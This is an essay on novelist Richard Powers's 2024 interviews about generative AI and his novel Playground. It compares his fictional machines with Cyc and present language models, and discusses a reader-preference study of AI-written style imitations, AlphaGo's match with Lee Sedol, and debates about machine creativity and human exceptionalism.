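# Richard Powers on generative AI: the interviews around Playground (2024)

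## Richard Powers, Playground and the 2024 interviews

Richard Powers, born in 1957, is an American novelist who has written about computing, genetics, music and the brain since 1985. He won the Pulitzer Prize in 2019 for *The Overstory*, a novel about trees and the people who fight to save them. His fourteenth novel, *Playground*, appeared in September 2024 and is about ocean life and the rise of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Powers toured with the book for about three months, and interviewers from newspapers, radio stations and podcasts asked him about both subjects. ChatGPT, which introduced many people to generative AI, had been available for just under two years when the tour began.

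### Physics, programming, fiction

Powers worked with computers before he published any fiction. As a boy in Bangkok he snorkelled on coral reefs and expected to become an oceanographer. He went to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to study physics instead, and read Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* in the summer after his first year. He recalls in a piece for The Booker Prizes that the book first made him want to write, and he soon changed his major to literature. He stayed for a master's degree in English and taught himself to program in his spare time.

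Programming then paid for the writing. Powers told The Paris Review (2002) that he did computer operations for a credit union in Boston, and that a freelancer in those years could take a six-week job, live on it for a few months and write. One employer was an exiled Spanish prince turned trader, for whom Powers wrote what he calls one of the first programs to hedge options in real time. He also listed a meeting with David Rumelhart at a Chicago conference among the things that have started him on a story. Rumelhart described neural networks to him there, years before the public had heard of them. Powers calls Rumelhart their "father", though researchers were already building such networks in the 1950s. Rumelhart was a psychologist whose work in the 1980s helped make them practical to train.

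Powers moved back to Urbana in 1992 and later taught at the university, so he saw the early web up close. In an email exchange for Literary Hub, he told the critic Jane Ciabattari that Illinois produced the first graphical web browser. The university's browser, Mosaic (1993), was the first to reach a wide public, but a few others preceded it. Two of his novels from those years deal with computing. In *Galatea 2.2* (1995), a character named Richard Powers teaches a neural network called Helen to read literature, and in *Plowing the Dark* (2000), a research team builds a virtual world.

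He later turned to writing about the non-human world. He credits the last chapter of Barbara Kingsolver's *Prodigal Summer* with showing him how thoroughly that world had disappeared from Western literary fiction. *The Overstory* followed in 2018 and *Bewilderment*, about mass extinction and the fear of it, in 2021. Powers (2024) explains in *Our Magnificent Ocean* that the oceans were the next step.

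On the podcast *First Draft*, Powers asked himself why such a book should also need AI, and his answer appears in Literary Hub's *Richard Powers on Catching Up with the Unconscious*. He argued that a story about being alive in 2024 has to show that people are adding "new and unprecedented, powerful agents" to the world while destroying much of its living variety. He also sees both subjects as ways to challenge human exceptionalism, the belief that humans are unique and autonomous and that everything else exists to serve them. He said people hold that belief about their inventions as well as about plants and animals.

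### Rules, networks and language models

AI changes over the decades that *Playground* covers. When Todd Keane, its main narrator, is a student at Illinois, the department is in what he calls "the golden age of symbolic artificial intelligence". Symbolic AI is the older approach, in which people write facts and rules by hand. A programmer might enter that a trout is a fish and that fish live in water, and the program can then derive that trout live in water. Anyone can inspect the reasoning, but somebody has to think of every fact and type it in. Todd interns on a project of roughly this kind, named CRIK, for "comprehensive representation of implicit knowledge".

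A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, weights them by the strength of each connection, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the connection strengths a little at a time, using examples rather than hand-written rules, until the network's output comes close to the right answers.

A large language model is a very large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer requests. The New York Review of Books essay *Bad Readers* gives the example of "just a matter of", whose likely continuations include "time", "practice" and "opinion". The model mostly retains such relationships, at every level of language, rather than the texts themselves. The essayist saw the consequences when chatbots misattributed a line from *Playground*. ChatGPT credited it to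 Dave Eggers for one reader and to Sierra Greer for the essayist, while Google's Gemini suggested a series by James S. A. Corey. A day later, ChatGPT replied that it could not locate the quotation. These were 2024 chatbots, and the essayist expected them to improve, perhaps quickly.

### The story and who tells it

Todd is fifty-seven, a billionaire, and has just learned that he has dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease that will take his memory and speech. He looks back on a wealthy, unhappy childhood near Chicago and on his friendship with Rafi Young, a Black student from a poor part of the city whom he met at an elite high school. They compete at chess and then at Go, an ancient board game with far more possible positions. At university Todd turns to code and Rafi to poetry. They often argue about computers. Todd expects machines to take over much of what people think is uniquely human,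 while Rafi insists that no machine will write poems or understand books.

The other two main characters are women. Ina Aroita, an artist who grew up on Pacific islands, had never set foot on a continent before arriving in Illinois. Rafi and Todd both fall in love with her, in different ways. Evelyne Beaulieu, whom Powers based partly on the oceanographer Sylvia Earle, tests an early aqualung in Montreal as a girl and becomes a famous diver and marine scientist. As a boy, Todd reads her book about the sea.

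Todd builds the Playground platform, a social media site that its users treat as a game. The game was Rafi's idea, and after their friendship ends badly, he demands a share of the money. Todd settles out of court.

In the other half of the novel, Rafi and Ina live on Makatea, an island in French Polynesia that mining companies stripped of phosphate for fertiliser in the early twentieth century. Evelyne, now in her nineties, lives there too. The Los Angeles Times' *Richard Powers’ latest epic* gives the island's population as 82. A group of Californian investors wants to use the island as a base for seasteading, which means building floating settlements at sea, beyond national regulation. The islanders have to weigh a hospital, a school and jobs against the chance that this is another round of colonialism, and they approve the proposal by a single vote.

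Readers then learn that Todd has been speaking his chapters to Profunda, the newest AI on the Playground platform. Profunda has made up the third-person chapters for him, using his memories and the public record of his friends' lives. In fact, Rafi has recently died of a heart attack, and Evelyne died in her seventies. Profunda invented the Makatea where both are alive to argue about the vote. Todd admires the story and asks for an ending. Profunda gives him one in which he sails to the island, finds his friends again, dies there and leaves Ina his fortune. She pays for what the islanders had hoped to gain from the investors, and they reverse the vote.

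An extract from the novel in Flaunt's *Richard Powers* supports this reading of the narration. In it, Todd addresses the machine as "the child of my games", able to "regenerate and realize all stories".

The twist affects what the interviews cover. Powers told the podcast host Zibby Owens that the ending makes it "a tough book to talk about", in a conversation published in full as Zibby Media's *Richard Powers, PLAYGROUND*. Most of his hosts were speaking to people who had not yet read the book. In print, at least, he and his hosts hardly discuss the machine as a storyteller, which is the boldest thing the novel does with AI.

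### Characters are not witnesses

This also makes it risky to credit Powers with a sentence about AI from *Playground*. Within the fiction, the passages that read like the usual all-knowing narrator are Profunda's. The first-person chapters are narrated by Todd, a dying man who has invested a fortune and a great deal of grief in the machine. Powers describes him as almost "a doubly unreliable narrator", since his memory is failing and the reader hears only his side of the break with Rafi. The Los Angeles Times reviewer quotes a line about "the machines that would doom us" and adds that Powers writes it, which is correct but doesn't show what Powers expects machines to do.

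The clearest example is on the Flaunt page, which prints an interview above the extract. In the extract, Todd thinks of everyone he has lost and resolves to bring them all back. He needs more users, more posts, and a machine that can read people's stories and explain them to him. By the end, he and the AI stand "on the threshold of raising all the dead". In the interview, Powers describes people around Stanford and Silicon Valley who have the same hope. They are waiting for the singularity, a predicted point at which technology advances beyond human understanding or control, and they think it will defeat death. Powers rejects that hope and says that "everything becomes infinitely dearer" without it, but a reader who had only the extract could easily think he shares it.

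Powers's views sometimes resemble those of his characters. NHPR's review, *Pulitzer Prize-winner Richard Powers plunges deep into the ocean in 'Playground'* (2024), opens with Evelyne's line, "If you want to make something smarter, teach it to play." Powers himself called play "the engine of evolution" when Ari Shapiro interviewed him for NPR. Only the interview remark is Powers speaking for himself, though, and it is about living things.

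Reviewers' inferences need the same care. Niall Harrison (2024), in *Playground by Richard Powers*, links Todd's defence that "All inventions come from everywhere" to the acknowledgments, where Powers thanks other authors whose work is "recombined in this book's genes". Harrison concludes that Powers "seems to be saying" that people should not be so quick to argue for human uniqueness. The acknowledgments are at least in Powers's own voice, but thanking other writers is weak evidence of a view about creative machines, and what he told interviewers is better evidence.

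### The interviews

Several conversations are available as text. Alex Clark interviewed Powers for the Guardian in *'I no longer have to save the world'* (2024), which AOL reposts in full. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Richard Powers' new book is filled with awe* (2024) includes a transcript of the NPR conversation. Hua Hsu profiled him for the New Yorker in *Tales from the New World* (2024). *Richard Powers on What We Do to the Earth* (2024), a blog post about that profile, quotes Powers declining to choose between awe, delight and terror: "I mean, all of them." In the blogger's words, the question was about "the environment, AI, etc." In *Richard Powers Is the Writer We Need Now* (2024), for the Canadian magazine The Tyee, Dorothy Woodend reports that they discussed "the possibilities inherent in AI", but she quotes nothing he said about them.

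Two more interviews are audio recordings with a little text. *First Draft* has the one printed answer, and Chartable's *Richard Powers* lists "immortality and talking to the dead" among the recording's topics. MPR News' *Richard Powers brings to life the death of the world’s oceans* (2024) includes a quotation about the purpose of his last three novels, without mention of AI.

The remaining eight have no public transcript on their pages. The notes for three of them don't mention AI: WBUR's *Author Richard Powers celebrates oceans* (2024), an eleven-minute radio segment; a New York Public Library podcast (2024); and Kobo in Conversation's *Joining Richard Powers on the Playground* (2024). The notes for the other five mention AI or the digital transformation, but in the words of the people promoting the programme. The note for KQED's *Richard Powers’ Novel ‘Playground’ Explores Vastness of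 Oceans and AI* includes the phrase "looming power of AI", and the note for Open Source's *Playground* (2024) includes the question whether digital technology "might undo the power of death". The other three are Barnes & Noble's *Poured Over*, KPFA's *Richard Powers, “Playground,” 2024* (2024) and the festival recording in Literary Arts' *Richard Powers*.

| Date (2024) | Outlet | Interviewer | Form | What it adds on AI |
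|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | The New Yorker | Hua Hsu | Text | Awe, delight and terror together, by way of a blog |
| 21 September | The Guardian | Alex Clark | Text | Humans "hemmed in" by very old and very new evolution |
| 24 September | NPR (Hawaiʻi Public Radio) | Ari Shapiro | Audio and transcript | Silicon Valley, colonialism and "new forms of intelligence" |
| 25 September | *Totally Booked with Zibby* (Zibby Media) | Zibby Owens | Audio and transcript | What is left for people if machines can do everything better |
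| 26 September | *Poured Over* (Barnes & Noble) | Chris Gillespie | Audio | Programme note only |
| 14 October | *Here & Now* (WBUR) | Robin Young | Audio | Nothing in text |
| 15 October | New York Public Library | Unnamed | Audio | Nothing in text |
| 24 October | Open Source | Christopher Lydon | Audio | Programme note only |
| 30 October | Kobo in Conversation | Nathan Maharaj | Audio | Nothing in text |
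| 31 October (recording) | KPFA | Richard Wolinsky | Audio | Programme note only |
| 2 November (recording) | Portland Book Festival (Literary Arts) | Andrew Proctor | Audio | Programme note only |
| 8 November | MPR News | Kerri Miller | Audio, one quotation | Nothing in text |
| 18 November | The Tyee | Dorothy Woodend | Text | AI as a topic, no quotation |
| Undated | Flaunt | Unnamed | Text | Rejection of the singularity and of victory over death |
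| Undated | Literary Hub | Jane Ciabattari | Text, by email | A coming upheaval in "the whole world of creation" |
| Undated | *First Draft* (Literary Hub) | Mitzi Rapkin | Audio, one answer in text | Why AI and the ocean belong in one book |
| Undated | *Forum* (KQED) | Unnamed | Audio | Programme note only |

Even the full transcripts are not completely reliable. NPR warns that a contractor produces its transcripts on a rush deadline and that the audio is the authoritative record. The Zibby Media transcript misspells both heroes' names and has the boys "playing a game with Jeff", where Powers clearly said "chess".

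## Language models, his hopes and fears, and the comparison with Galatea 2.2

Almost thirty years before he toured with *Playground*, Powers wrote *Galatea 2.2*, in which a machine called Helen learns language by reading. The Booker Prizes' *Where to start with Richard Powers* quotes him from an interview a year earlier as saying there is "nothing that ChatGPT does" that Helen doesn't do. The guide's writer agrees, as does an essayist in The New York Review of Books, who credits Powers with anticipating ChatGPT. Australian Book Review's *Electric sheep* (2024), a review of *Playground*, opens by describing Helen. Powers's remark is a general one about what the two machines can do. It leaves out how they learn, who teaches them and who owns them, which is where they differ most.

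### Helen's education

The narrator of *Galatea 2.2*, a blocked novelist also called Richard Powers, has a one-year post at a university research centre. There he meets Philip Lentz, a scientist who uses neural networks to model the brain. Lentz bets his colleagues that he can train a network to interpret literature as well as a student sitting the master's examination in English. Lentz will build the networks and the novelist will teach them.

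The machine in *Galatea 2.2* goes through versions lettered from A, each able to handle a bit more language than the last. Helen, version H, runs across many computers. The narrator reads to her, asks her questions, corrects her answers and starts her on the literary canon. In an interview with Neilson (1998), Powers called the novel "practically an excuse" to teach an Emily Dickinson poem to a machine, and said that its plain style imitates a child learning to read.

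Helen soon wants to know her age, sex and race, and, in the publisher's words, her "reason for existing". The narrator has kept the worst of the world from her, and when he finally lets her read the news, its violence makes her stop talking. He coaxes her into talking again by telling her the story of his life.

In the examination, Helen and a human student both comment on two lines from *The Tempest* in which Caliban tells newcomers not to fear the island's noises. The student writes a learned essay. Helen writes a few sentences about never having felt at home in a world that only people can hear and touch, says goodbye to her teacher and shuts herself down. The judge picks the student. The narrator learns that Lentz was experimenting on him as much as on the machine.

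Critics disagree about how much *Galatea 2.2* is about computers. Dahan-Gaida (2021) argues that the novel is less concerned with whether machines can think than with the troubled relation between nature and artifice. Powers similarly told Neilson that Helen is "less a machine than she is a reader's invention". His later claim about ChatGPT is more surprising because he didn't design Helen as a forecast.

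### Helen, CRIK and a present language model

*Playground* adds a third machine to the comparison, CRIK, a project the young Todd Keane works on. CRIK is symbolic AI, so people have to type in its knowledge.

| | CRIK | Helen | A present language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Facts and rules written by hand | The literary canon, then the news and her teacher's life | Trillions of words from books, journals, newspapers and websites |
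| Teacher | Programmers | One novelist, who reads to her and talks with her | An automated process, then people who write and rate answers |
| Aim of the training | None, since people edit the facts directly | Answers that satisfy her teacher | Predicting the next piece of text, then giving answers that score well |
| Body | None | None | None, though many models also take in images and sound |
| Test of success | Whether it draws the right conclusions | One examination answer against a student's | Benchmarks, users' ratings and blind comparisons |
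| Owner | A university project | A university project | Usually a company |

CRIK closely resembles the real project Cyc, though Powers does not name a model for it in his printed interviews. Lenat (1995) recalls that he and Mary Shepherd started Cyc in 1984 without much hope that it would work, because they saw "no alternative but to try". They had to find ways to write down what everyone knows about time, space, cause, intention and belief, and dozens of people entered it into the program. Lenat hoped that this knowledge would reach a critical mass in the mid-1990s, after which the program could learn more by reading.

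Lenat's article and *Galatea 2.2* came out in the same year, and Powers had backed the better method. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) revisits the uses Lenat had planned for Cyc, such as translation, grammar correction and understanding speech, and credits much of the progress on them to neural networks. The paper leaves open how far a system can get without the kind of common-sense knowledge in Cyc. But Lenat expected that a system would need to be given facts before it could learn by reading, and language models learned by reading without that step.

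In *Galatea 2.2*, Powers also anticipated the argument over whether such machines understand anything. The narrator never finds out whether Helen, the neural network he trains, understands or only simulates understanding. In *Playground*, Todd describes the same argument about the first chatbots, in which some people saw "glimmers of real understanding" and others "a pathetic pattern-completer".

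*Galatea 2.2* underestimated the scale of training. A person reading aloud at 150 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 12,000 years to get through a trillion words, so nobody could teach a present model as the narrator teaches Helen. Developers use almost any text they can get instead of choosing a canon, and the model learns mostly by predicting what comes next in the text, without a teacher. Helen also learns from each conversation as it happens, while a chatbot's connection strengths usually stay fixed when people talk to it. By *Playground*, Powers had updated his account of how an AI learns. Maitzen, in *Playing Us*, quotes Todd telling his AI that it learned "From everything we ever said and did and wrote and believed."

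The novel's biggest mistake is having Helen fail because she has no body and can't touch the world she has read about. Powers told Neilson that she comes to understand some of the horrors of existence but is "powerless to bump up against or do anything about them". This is a moving account of what it might be like to be Helen, but it was wrong as a prediction about examinations, because today's models also lack bodies and can write a competent essay on Caliban in seconds. Their ability to do so doesn't show whether the essay means anything to them.

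Helen, the AI in *Galatea 2.2*, has no customers, and nobody hopes to make money from her. Powers noticed this gap himself. After finishing the novel, he told Neilson, he wondered what really "did her in" and decided it was business, which "pays the bills" and which none of his novels had yet faced. He went on to write *Gain* (1998), about a corporation. By contrast, companies built ChatGPT and its rivals as products, and in *Playground* a billionaire owns the AI.

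His claim that ChatGPT does nothing Helen doesn't do is therefore fair for a conversation about books, but not more broadly, since Helen doesn't write software or answer millions of people at once. Unlike ChatGPT, Helen asks questions because she wants the answers, or seems to, and she leaves when she has had enough. A chatbot can write as good a farewell as hers, but it normally does so because someone has asked for one.

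### Hopes and fears

At the end of their email exchange, Ciabattari asked Powers what he was working on next. He replied that he was not sure he would "continue to publish the way I do right now". He said that "the whole world of creation is about to change" and that nobody could foresee how. He expected "mind-boggling creations" within a few years and doubted that people were ready for them.

He doesn't mention AI in that answer, though given the novel he was promoting, he almost certainly meant it. "Creation" might mean the making of art or the whole made world, and he doesn't say what being ready would involve. He also doesn't say that machines are the reason for his doubt about publishing. In the same answer he calls touring the most demanding part of the process for an introvert who spends most of his time alone in the woods. He still planned to keep writing. He told Ciabattari that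 he would be "playing with words" for as long as he could, and in the Guardian interview that AOL carries, he said "It's not that I'm done" and called writing an infinite game, one that people play in order to keep playing.

In Hua Hsu's New Yorker profile, as the blog Kottke quotes it, Powers said of the inspiration for *Playground*: "I had this sense that we were living through this ethical moment again." Hsu introduces the line by recalling Powers's part in the personal computing of the 1970s and the early internet of the 1990s, so the earlier moment is presumably one of those. If so, the comparison expresses worry, because *Playground* is partly about how much people failed to foresee the last time.

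The profile *Richard Powers on What We Do to the Earth* also quotes him refusing to choose between awe, delight and terror. He asks his questioner, "Don't you feel all of them?" His answer is honest, but nobody could check it against events because it is consistent with any outcome.

He sounds more hopeful when he talks about where AI comes from. In the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Mother Ocean* (2025), an interviewer asked what the ocean and AI have in common, and Powers replied, "AI started in the ocean along with the rest of us." He explained that single cells and digital creations are part of one web of things that evolve and explore their surroundings through play. This is a reason to find AI less alien, but not much of a reason to expect it to be harmless, since sharks and viruses belong to the same web.

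In the interviews available as text, Powers doesn't discuss losing control of AI or how governments should regulate it. He comes closest to discussing loss of control on *First Draft*, where he calls AI systems "powerful agents" and doubts that people are ready. Regulation comes up only as something that the backers of seasteading want to escape, for instance in the NPR conversation. He may have said more in the recordings that have no transcript, such as the Portland Book Festival conversation, which covers how he came to combine the ocean with AI, according to Literary Arts.

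### How well machines write

Powers's expectation of "mind-boggling creations" is easier to test, at least if it includes writing. Harrison thinks the novel takes a side on machine creativity. He says Todd and Rafi's long argument follows the history of AI. Computers master chess, which Rafi sees as a kind of story, and then Go, which seems to demand more creativity, and each time people decide that the real test lies elsewhere. In Harrison's reading, this pattern leads Powers to doubt that machine learning is inherently incapable of "rich, robust, and convincing" art. Harrison sums up the attitude by noting that people "haven't made much money betting against" machine creativity so far.

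Harrison infers this from a novel, and the argument has a weakness. A program can learn chess or Go by playing itself millions of times because the rules determine who won, whereas no rule determines whether a paragraph is good. The record of failed predictions is a reason to distrust the next confident claim that machines will never do something, but it doesn't prove that they will do it.

The New York Review essayist is much less impressed by what chatbots produce. The essayist writes that they have "a genius for mimicry" but no knowledge, and that "plausible and untrustworthy" is the wrong combination for people who use them to look things up. When asked who had compared his work to planting oaks instead of mushrooms, ChatGPT named the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted, but it was John J. Carty, the chief engineer of AT&T, talking about telephones. The essayist blames AI developers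 for choosing to put seeming right ahead of being right, perhaps under the influence of Alan Turing's idea that an intelligent machine should be able to pass for a person.

That complaint is strong against a reference tool but much weaker against a machine that writes fiction, because a novelist's job is to make up plausible things. The essayist partly concedes this by admitting that the three authors the chatbots wrongly named "might very well have written" a passage like the one from *Playground*.

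Powers told Neilson that he typed his first novel into an early personal computer and wrote programs to count its words per sentence and syllables per word. He then adjusted the chapters until each of the book's three strands had a distinct profile. Language models learn such patterns, and many subtler ones, without anyone specifying them.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI imitations of celebrated authors with imitations by trained writers. The writers came from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated one of fifty authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers and models followed the same detailed instructions about content. Readers then saw unlabelled pairs of one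 human and one AI passage, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were the 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The researchers ran the contest in two ways. In the first, the models had only the instructions and a few examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a ChatGPT model (trained it further) on an author's complete works, separately for each of thirty authors.

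| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Closer in style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The first figure in each cell is an odds ratio, and anything above 1 favours the AI. These ratios make the results look more lopsided than they were, because each divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages are the approximate share of pairs that the AI won.

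When the AI was given only instructions, it lost badly among trained readers, though general readers already thought it wrote slightly better. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred it on both questions. The trained readers' preference on quality is the least certain of these results (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.02). The general readers hardly agreed about which passages were better, so their result averages very different tastes.

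Fine-tuning also made the AI text hard to detect. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97 per cent of the passages produced without fine-tuning and 3 per cent of those produced with it. Chakrabarty and his co-authors attribute the reversal to the loss of telltale habits such as clichés. Their figures only partly support this, since the stylistic features they measured explained about 16 per cent of the trained readers' dislike of detectable text. The median cost of training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words was $81.

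Both the models and the human writers in the experiment were imitating Han Kang, so the models didn't have to write better than she does, and a good writer may be a poor mimic. The passages were short and the instructions supplied the content, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could plan a novel or have a reason to write one. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent without help, though they expected that to change. The models tested were from 2024, and their successors are far more capable. Even so, the result fits Harrison's reading better than Rafi's confidence that no machine will ever write poems. It also differs from the contest in *Galatea 2.2*, where Helen loses to one graduate student, because these models beat a group of writing graduates.

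Some writers have since changed their minds about the technology, or changed their methods. In *AI and the Future of Writing* (2026), a Yale Review conversation with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann and the playwright and novelist Ayad Akhtar, one speaker says that it is "too easy" to dismiss language models as mere prediction, and that they seem less simple the more you experiment with them. In an essay in the same issue, which *What Was AI?* introduces, Christopher Sorrentino describes how AI revived his fiction after writing had stopped feeling like an experiment.

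## What AI may do to human self-understanding

Powers's main argument about AI is that it will upset the story people tell about themselves, and that how much it frightens them depends on which story they tell. He makes this argument in parts across several interviews, never in full in any one.

### The argument

In *An extract from Playground by Richard Powers*, Powers admits that he had come to see people, "in their isolated exceptionalism", as the only subject worth a story. He regards this habit as fairly recent. He told Flaunt that for most of history, people told stories about a living world that might be indifferent or hostile to them. Then, he said, "We won the war, and we disappeared into the social and psychological world." This is a fair complaint about a lot of twentieth-century fiction, but the belief in human exceptionalism is much older. In Genesis, God gives humans dominion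 over the fish, the birds and everything that moves on the earth.

Powers answers the belief with ecology. People are far from self-sufficient, since other living things make the atmosphere, clean the water and supply all the food, and humans also appeared late in the history of life. On *First Draft*, as Literary Hub prints it, he called humanity "a very small story that's hanging off of a very large one", because life had been evolving in the oceans for billions of years before any of it came ashore.

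AI also challenges the belief because, in Powers's view, people hold it about their inventions too. In the Guardian interview republished by AOL, he said people are "about to be hemmed in by both sides", by evolution that is very old and evolution that is very new.

Powers thinks people's response to a challenge to human centrality depends on what they count as winning. If winning means "total domination and control", he told Flaunt, any such challenge will cause anxiety, and people who think they are the whole story face a "great holy terror". If they instead keep their capacity to make meaning and accept that "we're not the only ones who can do this", he says, the world becomes "almost insanely interesting". Powers is talking about air, water and food in that passage, and the interviewer extends the terror to technology. The extension is reasonable, because Powers makes the same link himself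 on *First Draft* and in the Guardian.

The argument conflates three beliefs: that humans are unique, that they are autonomous, and that everything else exists to serve them. Ecology refutes the belief in autonomy and makes it very hard to defend the belief that everything else exists to serve humans. It is much weaker evidence against uniqueness, since a species can depend on plankton for oxygen and still be the only one that writes novels. AI does threaten the belief in uniqueness, but it is a bad counterexample to the belief that everything else exists to serve humans, because companies build it to be useful to people.

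People can also respond with something other than terror or fascination. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang says that big technological changes make people rethink a lot but "don't automatically change our fundamental values". Parents who loved their children before, he says, should go on loving them. Plenty of people find meaning in their families, faith or work and never assumed that only humans could make meaning, so they have less to give up than Powers implies.

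### Play instead of control

In *Richard Powers on Chronicling Our Relationship with Nature and Technology*, Powers told Ciabattari that two books were central to creating *Playground*. One is *Homo Ludens* (1938), in which the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga argues that play is older than civilisation and that law, ritual and poetry all grew out of it. In Huizinga's account, play is free, done for its own sake, and set within a boundary of time and space where special rules hold. A chessboard and a stage are both such "magic circles". Powers read the book at twenty-one and was shocked by the claim about play's age, until he reflected that animals play too, which makes play hundreds of millions of years older than any city.

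Powers then goes further than Huizinga and calls play the engine of evolution. This is literally wrong, because Huizinga's players choose to play and can stop, while no organism agrees to natural selection and the losers often die young. But evolution does work by trial and error, without a goal, and Powers's comparison depends mainly on that similarity. He described the process to Ciabattari as "tinkering play".

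The other book is *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986) by James Carse, a scholar of religion. A finite game has fixed players, rules and boundaries, and ends when somebody wins. An infinite game has no winner, and its players change the rules whenever play is in danger of ending. Finite games can take place inside an infinite one. A chess match ends, for example, but people go on playing chess. In his NPR interview, Powers describes Todd and Rafi's constant effort to beat each other as the finite game. He sees evolution as an infinite game and thinks culture should be one too.

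Mortality matters here because control only makes sense as an aim in a game that someone can win, and nobody wins against death. Powers told Flaunt that people can reach the playful state of mind "when we accept our own mortality", and that simply being aware of things is then deeply meaningful. Carse's infinite players similarly expect to die in the middle of the game and play so that others can continue it. On NPR, Powers called awe and wonder "moves in that game" and said he found it "hugely consoling" that human existence is such a late chapter. Not everyone will find this consoling, because a person can fully accept dying and still want a great deal of control over what happens to their grandchildren.

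### Lee Sedol and the game of Go

This has already been tested in Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the most famous moment, the program's 37th move in the second game. Its engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before replying, and he lost the game. He retired in 2019, aged thirty-six, explaining that even the top-ranked player now faced "an entity that cannot be defeated" (Inquirer, *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'*).

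On the finite view, the machine had taken away what mattered, because being the best no longer meant what it had. On the infinite view, players had lost very little and gained new moves. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, written during the match, includes a comment that professionals had become more interested in playing and were reconsidering moves they used to consider bad. Google had a product to promote, but later events support the comment. In Jang's *The More You Use AI, the More New "Human Moves" Appear* (2026), a report for the Korean newspaper Financial News, Lee says that professionals have studied AI for so long that they have begun to play a distinctively human Go again.

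In July 2026, the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, lost one game to the program KataGo and then won two. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls the result an encouraging sign of human capabilities. Seoul Shinmun's *Shin Jin-seo Is First Human to Break Through KataGo's Wall* (2026) reports that Shin had a handicap in his favor, starting with two stones already on the board. The handicap shows how far ahead the machines are. It is also a good example of an infinite game, since Go players have long used extra stones to give unequal opponents a real contest.

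Lee's own account of his loss is harder to reconcile with Powers's view. In 2019 Lee talked about rank. But in *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026), also for Financial News, he says that he learned Go as an art, that an art shouldn't have right answers, and that once AI arrived, players were in effect studying from the answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the game and inspire others, and he saw no way to do that when everyone had to understand the machine and follow it. He would still play AlphaGo again, and considers it an honour to have been the first.

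These are the regrets of an infinite player, someone who cares more about the game than about winning. Powers recommends that attitude, and Lee, at least as he remembers it seven years later, already had it. Because of AlphaGo, he lost his part in deciding where the game went next. He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation. Lee told Jang that AI has also widened the gap between professionals, and that understanding three of every ten moves it suggests is enough to put a player among the best.

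### Whether a machine can mean anything

Powers's argument depends on AI systems being agents, and probably makers of meaning as well. "Agent" fits better now than it did in 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. Developers now build models that work towards a goal over many steps, and Lee speaks of "agentic AI" as the norm. Whether such a system wants anything is a separate question, which people already disagreed about in 2016. After move 37, Lee said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of its engineers called it "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches this kind of machine learning at Cornell, basically agrees with him. Both could be right, because a simple procedure can find a move that nobody had thought of, but neither remark implies that AlphaGo meant anything by the move.

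Chiang makes the opposing case in his New Yorker essay "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", which appeared a few weeks before *Playground*. He told Michigan Public that a novelist needs control over every sentence, and that nobody can have that control through a short prompt. *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025) records a 2025 restatement in which he calls art "a concentrated form of intention". On this view, generative AI dilutes intention because it turns a small input into a large output.

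Chiang illustrates this with a kiosk. A customer types in an idea for a book, and a librarian behind the kiosk finds the closest match in a vast library, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the customer is a plagiarist, even if an innocent one. He doesn't object to a tool that gets a writer writing. He mentions that Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, but Dick still had to write the novel.

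This is a strong argument that the person who types a prompt isn't the author of what comes out. It doesn't rule out that the model is the author, which Chiang doubts for other reasons. He asks his audience to imagine a machine that produces a deeply moving picture at every press of a button. He thinks nobody could be enraptured by all of them, because knowing another press will bring another picture makes each one disposable. He concludes that a work's value lies partly in what people know about how it was made. If so, blind comparisons of human and machine writing, like the one Chakrabarty and colleagues ran, leave out part of what readers care about.

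Chiang also told Erickson that it takes at least twenty years of care to make a competent and trustworthy person, and that there may be no quicker way. Helen gets a short version of that upbringing in *Galatea 2.2*, but no language model gets anything like it.

Powers could answer Chiang's account of value by pointing to a coral reef, which he finds full of meaning even though no one intended it or made any choices about it. Intention therefore can't be necessary for a thing to matter to people. This is a good reply, but it only shows that people could find meaning in what a machine produces. For Powers's remark that "we're not the only ones who can do this" to be true, the machine would have to make meaning itself.

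He has better grounds for saying this about animals than about language models. In the Guardian interview, he criticises the life sciences for discouraging comparisons between humans and other species, which he says ended up "abetting human exceptionalism". A person and a manta ray share ancestors, nerves and many needs, so some comparison is justified. A language model learns from billions of sentences by people describing their feelings, and would produce similar sentences whether or not it had feelings itself, so caution about attributing a mind to it is more than prejudice.

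AI's origin also weakens the comparison with reefs. When Powers told the University of Illinois Alumni Association that living cells and digital creations belong to one web, he was stressing what they share. But reefs make people feel small because they evolved without human help and would carry on without humans. Companies build language models from human text for human customers, so someone determined to believe that everything revolves around people could see the models as support for that belief.

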